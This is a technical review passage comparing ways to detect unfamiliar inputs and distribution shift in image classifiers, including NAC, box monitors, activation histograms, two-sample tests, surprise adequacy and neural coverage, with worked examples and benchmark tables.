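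In a comparison with 21 earlier detectors, NAC detected an average of 82% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 results ranged from 78% for handwritten digits to 26% for photographs of places. The ImageNet results are reported as AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one (50% is guessing). NAC averaged 95.3% for a ResNet-50 and 93.2% for the transformer. Another detector, ASH, did slightly better on the ResNet-50, at 95.7%, but was no better than guessing on the transformer, so NAC had the highest average over the two.

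NAC's performance depends on its settings, particularly α. On CIFAR-10 with one layer, it detected 60% of unfamiliar images at α = 1, 77% at α = 100 and 7% at α = 1,000. Using too many sections also made detection worse, probably because 1,000 training images can't fill them evenly. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using separate validation data, which a tester would also need.

A low NAC score is better evidence that an input is unfamiliar than that the network gets it wrong. In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted NAC to networks that predict numbers and tested it on ten datasets. They created unfamiliar inputs by shifting ordinary ones by about four standard deviations, a very large shift. NAC separated the unfamiliar inputs from the ordinary ones better than two standard methods did on six of the ten datasets.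 But on ordinary data, its scores had the weakest correlation of the three with the size of the network's errors on seven of the ten.

### Ranking models with NAC

Liu and colleagues also used NAC to predict which version of a network will perform best on new kinds of data. They average a neuron's coverage over all its sections, then average over neurons. With M = 50, a neuron whose training states fully cover 20 sections and leave the rest empty scores 0.4. They compute the score from training data alone, on the idea that a network is less likely to fail if its training data covered more of its possible states.

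They tested this on four image collections, each with four kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches. They trained each network on three kinds and tested it on the fourth. During training they saved a version every 300 steps and ranked the versions by NAC. They then compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy on the fourth kind, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The usual method ranks versions by accuracy on held-out data from the three training kinds.

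| Network | Correlation, NAC | Correlation, held-out accuracy | Accuracy of NAC's choice | Accuracy of usual choice | Accuracy of best version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 62.5% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 68.5% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Small transformer | 0.66 | 0.62 | 61.7% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| Large transformer | 0.41 | 0.30 | 74.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% |

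NAC gave the better average ranking for all four networks, but it closed at most about a third of the gap between the usual choice and the best version. The versions in these experiments came from the same training run, so the results don't show that NAC can rank networks with different designs.

### How the detectors compare on newer benchmarks

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark that runs detectors on the same trained networks. It separates "near" images, which resemble the training data but show other classes, from "far" images, such as textures or house numbers. The Gram matrix check does much worse on OpenOOD than in Sastry and Oore's 2019 tests. For a CIFAR-10 network, it detects 66% of house-number images, compared with 97.6% in 2019, and 5% of textures. *BootOOD* (2025) gives its detection rates on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as 14% for near images and 16% for far ones.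 The networks differ from those of 2019 and the code may too, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the method.

Box monitors have performed better after some changes. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no check with a count of out-of-range values. For each channel, they record the lowest value, the highest value, and the share of positions where the channel is active. The number of boxes per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, so a CIFAR-10 class has about 70 boxes of about 70 images. With so few images in a box, a clean image has a roughly 1 in 36 chance of falling outside the range for any one value, so a monitor that rejected images for a single out-of-range value would reject almost everything. The score is the count for the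 best-fitting box of the predicted class. A second version averages the counts over all classes, weighted by the network's class probabilities.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate on OpenOOD. The NAC figures come from Liu and colleagues, whose main comparison uses only far images. The other figures come from Yahiaoui and colleagues. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from an input's activations to the closest stored training activations.

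| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 52% | 68% | 45% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbours | 66% | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Gram matrices | 9% | 28% | 8% | 36% |
| Box counts, weighted | 66% | 80% | 42% | 58% |
| NAC | – | 82% | – | 60% |

On far images, box counts and NAC perform similarly, and both do much better than the highest class probability. Box counts and NAC also perform equally on ImageNet's far images with a ResNet-50, at 78% each. On CIFAR-100's near images, the highest class probability does better than box counts. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding earlier layers to the boxes improved detection of far images but reduced it for CIFAR-100's near images. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which near images share with the training data.

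*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) includes NAC in a harder test, which also counts altered photographs of the known classes as familiar. For near images, NAC's AUROC was 49.6% on ImageNet-200, no better than guessing, and 59.5% on the full ImageNet. For far images, it was 67.0% on ImageNet-200 and 87.5% on the full ImageNet. Detectors score lower on this test if they react to changes in style or image quality when the class is known. Someone looking for distribution shift would want a detector to react to those changes, so a low score here matters less for that purpose.

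Near images remain difficult for every detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on eight classifiers, using unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no detector caught more than 36% of these images on any classifier. NAC detected between 3% and 33%, depending on the classifier, and had the highest detection rate on two of the eight. The most consistent detectors were variants of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from a class average while allowing for how neurons vary together. On every classifier, one of these variants had the highest detection rate or was within 2.3 percentage points of it.

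## Methods that compare how often activations occur

KMNC records whether activations reach each section of a neuron's range, but not how often. A test set can therefore reach every section and stay inside every range even when its activations are concentrated at values that were rare in the training data. Methods that keep the counts, or the distances between activations, can detect such a shift.

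### One neuron with four sections

Take a neuron with k = 4 and a test set of 1,000 inputs that land in its sections as follows:

| Section | Share of training inputs | Share of test inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 70% | 10% |
| 2nd | 20% | 20% |
| 3rd | 9% | 30% |
| 4th | 1% | 40% |

KMNC is 100% and no test input leaves the range, so none of the three measures indicates a shift. An unshifted test set of this size would almost certainly reach all four sections too, since its chance of missing the rarest one is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

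The Kullback-Leibler divergence does. It adds up, over the sections, the test share times the logarithm of the test share divided by the training share:

−0.195 + 0 + 0.361 + 1.476 = 1.64

Identical histograms would give 0. Most of the total comes from the fourth section, where test inputs are 40 times as common as training inputs.

The divergence becomes infinite if a single test input lands in a section that no training input reached. Kim and colleagues compared activation histograms using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each histogram with the average of the two. Here the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.27, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69.

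Divergences also have a no-shift baseline, because two samples from the same source differ by chance. With k sections, m test inputs and a very large profiling set, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of an unshifted test set averages about (k − 1) / (2m), which is 0.0015 here. This baseline shrinks as the test set grows, whereas the baselines for KMNC, NBC and SNAC rise. But it also grows with k. At k = 1,000 and m = 1,000 it is about 0.5, so histograms need far fewer sections than KMNC usually has.

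### Matching the histograms of data in use

Section counts can help a developer decide which new inputs to label. A hospital that adopts a network for reading scans can easily collect scans of its own patients, but confirming each diagnosis may take a biopsy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, choose a small sample that represents the whole collection:

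1. Run all the unlabelled inputs through the network and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
2. Cut each neuron's range into 20 equal sections and compute the share of inputs in each.
3. Start the sample with 30 random inputs.
4. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs, and add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the whole collection.
5. Repeat step 4 until the sample is as large as the labelling budget allows. Then label it and compute the network's accuracy on it.

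The method uses cross entropy to measure how closely the sample matches the collection. Cross entropy is minus the sum, over all sections, of each section's share in the collection times the logarithm of its share in the sample. It is lowest when every section has the same share in both.

Li and colleagues compared these samples with random samples of the same size, from 35 to 180 inputs. Across 20 experiments, the variance of the accuracy estimate was 38% to 71% of its variance with random samples, so the method needed roughly half as many labels for the same precision. Choosing 100 inputs took 8 seconds for LeNet-5 and 7 minutes for VGG-19.

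The histogram method also reduced variance when the data had shifted. A simpler approach, which groups inputs by the network's confidence and samples more heavily from the uncertain ones, did better than the histograms when the network suited the data. But when Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5 with the labels of two digits swapped, the simpler approach had about three times the variance of random sampling, because the network was confidently wrong. The histogram method had half the variance of random sampling.

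Li and colleagues also show that if we treat every section as equally common in the collection, the sample with the lowest cross entropy spreads its inputs evenly over the sections, which coverage also rewards. For the neuron above, that means 25% in each section, although 70% of the training inputs fall in the first and 1% in the fourth. Coverage therefore amounts to matching a uniform histogram instead of the histogram of real data.

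The method compares one neuron at a time, so, like KMNC, it misses shifts that change only the combinations of activations across neurons. Counting combinations directly is impractical because a layer of 84 neurons with 20 sections each has about 10<sup>109</sup> of them, and almost all would be empty.

### Reshaping an old test set

Sometimes the developer can't collect the new inputs, for example because a car's cameras film people in the street. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose that the device keep only a histogram of each monitored neuron's activations. A program then removes as few images as possible from the original labelled test set to make its histograms match those from the road, and the developer recomputes the accuracy on the remaining images.

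Two histograms match if no section's share differs by more than a chosen amount ε. In the four-section neuron, the largest difference is 60 percentage points. Removing an image to improve the match for one neuron can worsen it for another, so the program has to consider all the neurons together. It gives each image a variable that is 1 if the image is removed and 0 if it is kept, and passes the problem to an integer-programming solver.

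Cheng and colleagues derive the sections without profiling. They carry the lowest and highest possible pixel values through the network layer by layer, which gives bounds that no activation can exceed. Every input therefore lands in some section, and there is no out-of-range region.

They tried this on handwritten digits. The digits 7, 8 and 9 each made up about 20% of the test set but were much rarer among the 5,300 "operational" images. The program matched 20 neurons to within one percentage point per section, usually in under 15 minutes on a laptop. In most runs, the class proportions of the reshaped set moved closer to the operational ones, even though the matching used no labels. SNAC can entirely miss this kind of shift, which is the kind in the summer flu clinic example. The trial did not check whether the recomputed accuracy matched the network's real accuracy on the new images.

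Removing images can't supply what the test set lacks. For example, if a test set of 10,000 images has the training shares in the table above and the operational data have the test shares, the fourth section holds only 100 test images. These must make up 40% of the reshaped set, so at most 250 images can stay. If the network's accuracy is around 90%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate rises from 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

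### Statistical tests on the network's outputs

A two-sample test asks how often two samples from the same distribution would differ as much as the two in hand. The answer allows for the sizes of both samples, so the tester doesn't have to work out a separate no-shift baseline. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways of applying such tests to images. The best one used the class probabilities that an ordinary classifier outputs:

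1. Run held-out inputs and test inputs through the network and record the probability it gives each class.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares, meaning the shares of inputs at or below each value. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value, and report a shift if the smallest is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division (the Bonferroni correction) allows for running several tests at once.

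In the four-section neuron, 70% of the training inputs and 10% of the test inputs lie in the first section, which gives a gap of 0.6. With ten classes, 10,000 held-out inputs and 100 test inputs, a gap of about 0.17 is enough to report a shift.

The correction raises the required gap only moderately when testing hidden neurons the same way. With 1,000 test inputs, the gap must be 0.057 for ten outputs and about 0.091 for all 94,059 neurons of ResNet-50.

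Rabanser and colleagues altered digits and CIFAR-10 images in ten ways, from faint noise to large rotations, and measured how often each method detected a shift. Tests on the class probabilities detected 47% of the shifts with 100 test images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Large changes were easy to detect, but faint noise was detected only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

Missing classes were also hard to detect because the gap can be small. Rabanser and colleagues removed 10%, half or all of the images from one of ten classes. If the network separates that class well, the gaps are about 0.009, 0.047 and 0.1. The table compares these gaps with the smallest detectable gap, assuming 10,000 held-out images.

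| Test images | Smallest detectable gap | Cases with a larger gap | Measured detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.124 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.079 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 2 of 3 | 70% |

The shift at the flu clinic should be much easier to detect. The share of flu patients falls from 33% to 2%, so a network that separates them well would show a gap of about 0.31, and 100 patients should be enough to detect it.

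The test also detected a shift in the standard split of the handwritten digits, which most of the coverage experiments treat as shift-free. The training 6s lean slightly to the right, and the test 6s are more open and centred. This difference did not harm the classifier, and it seems too small to affect SNAC much, since two of the three LeNets that Ma and colleagues tested had SNAC values almost exactly equal to the no-shift value. The shift is still a good reason to measure the baseline on a random split.

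A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects from the other. The shift test detected the change, but accuracy didn't drop.

Testing each output separately can miss a change in how outputs vary together. The maximum mean discrepancy compares whole vectors of outputs. It measures how similar inputs are to others in their own sample and subtracts how similar they are to inputs in the other sample. In these experiments, the whole-vector tests detected at most 61% of the shifts with 1,000 images, no better than the separate tests.

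### Distance from the training activations

Surprise adequacy scores each input separately by comparing its list of activation values with those of the training inputs. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* defines two versions.

The likelihood-based version places a small bell curve on each training input of the predicted class and adds up the curves to estimate how densely those inputs cluster around the new input. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that density, so a density of 0.1 gives 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

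The distance-based version finds the nearest training input that the network assigns to the same class, then finds the training input from any other class that is closest to that one. The score is the first distance divided by the second. If an input classified as a cat lies 3 units from the nearest training cat, and that cat lies 6 units from the nearest dog, the score is 0.5. If the first distance were 12 units, the score would be 2. This version only works for classifiers, whereas the likelihood-based version also works for tasks such as predicting a steering angle.

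Both scores use all the activations in a layer jointly, so they can detect familiar values in an unfamiliar combination. This can be compared with range coverage using adversarial images made from CIFAR-10 photographs, which the paper added to the test set in batches of 1,000. Adding 1,000 ordinary photographs instead should raise SNAC by about one point.

| Altered with | Rise in SNAC (percentage points) | AUROC of distance-based surprise |
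| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1.1 | 77% |
| BIM, version A | 0.1 | 73% |
| BIM, version B | 33.3 | 72% |
| JSMA | 0.1 | 89% |
| CW | 0.5 | 93% |

SNAC reacted strongly to the kind of image that surprise separated least well from clean photographs, and hardly at all to the kind that surprise separated best, so the two approaches can complement each other. It is harder to predict which of them will react to a given alteration. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs without changing ResNet-50's answers. With the PGD method, SNAC stayed at 0 while the surprise scores spread over many new values, and with CW the reverse happened.

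Detection also depends on the choice of layer. On digits, likelihood-based surprise detected CW images with an AUROC above 99% in three layers but only 38% in the last hidden layer, where the altered images tended to score as less surprising than clean ones. All these tests used deliberately altered images, so they don't show how well surprise detects a natural shift such as a new hospital or camera.

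The paper also turns the scores into a coverage measure by dividing the range from 0 to an upper limit into sections and counting how many the test set reaches. This measure is worse than the scores for detecting shift, because it again records only whether each section was reached, and the count depends on the size of the test set. Comparing the test scores with those of held-out inputs, for example with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, would be better.

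### Covariance between neurons

Neural coverage (NLC), Yuan and colleagues' replacement for range coverage, uses each layer's covariance matrix. The matrix contains each neuron's variance and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if they rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. NLC averages the absolute values of the entries in each matrix, then sums these averages over the layers.

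This can detect values inside a gap in the training range, which NBC and SNAC ignore. In a two-neuron example from Yuan and colleagues, adding a few points in the empty space between clusters raises the total of the matrix from 13.2 to 13.4. Adding a new cluster raises it to 14.6.

However, taking absolute values discards the direction of the relationship between neurons. In the earlier example of two neurons that rise together in training and move in opposite directions in the test set, each has a variance of 1.25, and the covariance changes from +1.25 to −1.25. NLC is 1.25 in both cases, so it misses the reversal. Pooling the two sets doesn't help, because the covariances cancel and the score falls to 0.625. Yuan and colleagues only update NLC when it rises.

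In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues also object that the update rule makes NLC depend on the order of the inputs. Over 20 random orderings, the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 10.4% on ImageNet. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the other layers have little effect on the score. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume the activations occupy. That would distinguish some patterns that NLC confuses, but not the reversal above, because with two neurons the determinant depends on the covariance only through its square.

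Their main complaint, that NLC can fall when a tester adds inputs, matters less for detecting shift. Without the update rule, a covariance settles towards a fixed value as the test set grows, which makes it suitable for comparing two datasets. A tester could drop the rule, keep the signs of the covariances, and compare the training and test matrices entry by entry.

As it stands, NLC responds weakly to altered data. It rose by 0.20 for PGD and 0.13 for CW on the 1,000 altered photographs described above, compared with 1.03 for the 10,000 ordinary test images.

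### Features learned from the inputs

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, leave the network under test out of the measurement altogether. They train a variational autoencoder on the training inputs, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Some of these numbers correspond to recognisable features, such as an object's size or position. The method then works like this:

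1. Reject any test input that a separate detector finds too unlike the training data.
2. Compress the remaining inputs, and ignore numbers that barely vary from one input to another.
3. Cut the scale of each remaining number into intervals that should each hold an equal share of the training data.
4. Count how many intervals, or combinations of intervals, the test inputs reach, and divide by the number that ordinary inputs could reach.

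In their example, the detector rejects an entirely black image and accepts three images of simple shapes. Each of five numbers has four intervals, and the three accepted images together reach 11 of the 20 intervals, or 55%.

Because step 3 gives the intervals equal shares, the no-shift baseline doesn't depend on the shape of a distribution, whereas KMNC's does. If nothing has shifted and the autoencoder fits well, each of the four intervals has probability 1 − 0.75<sup>m</sup> of being reached by at least one of m inputs. For three inputs that is 58%, or an average of 11.6 of the 20 intervals, so the 55% in the example is about what three ordinary images would give.

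Dola and colleagues report that their measure responds more to varied test inputs than range coverage does, and that it rises with the number of inputs that cause errors. For detecting shift, the rejections in step 1 are probably more informative than the score. If the detector rejects 30% of a test set, the set is clearly unusual, but the coverage of the other 70% may look normal. The score also misses changes in proportions, because it too uses yes-or-no marks.

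### What each method needs

| Method | Can detect, unlike range coverage | What the tester keeps as a reference | Access to the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section histograms | Changed frequencies inside the range | k counts per neuron | Activations |
| Tests on class probabilities | Changed class proportions | Outputs for held-out inputs | Outputs only |
| Surprise adequacy | Unfamiliar combinations of activations | Activations of every training input | Activations |
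| NLC | Wider joint spread | One covariance matrix per layer | Activations |
| Input distribution coverage | Unlikely inputs, through its filter | A trained autoencoder and a detector | None |

Histograms require the smallest change to KMNC. The program already works out which section each activation falls in, so it only has to count the activations in each section instead of marking the section as covered. Surprise adequacy is among the slower methods, and its distance-based version took Yuan and colleagues over 12 hours on ImageNet. NLC is fast, but its memory use grows with the square of a layer's size. Input distribution coverage requires training a second network, an autoencoder, but the same autoencoder can be reused for every network trained on the same data.

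Tests on class probabilities are the only ones here that a customer could run on a model over the internet, if the model returns probabilities and the customer has a reference sample. These tests can't detect a difference that leaves the outputs unchanged, but a tester with access to the hidden layers might.

The methods also differ in how easily a tester can explain an alarm. Anyone can check a claim such as "70% of the training inputs land in this section, but only 10% of the test inputs do." An NLC score has no natural scale, and Yuan and colleagues report values from 0.61 to more than 20,000 for ordinary test images, depending on the network and dataset. Rabanser and colleagues found the 6s by training another classifier to distinguish the two datasets and looking at the images it classified most confidently. Looking at such images often explains a shift better than any score.
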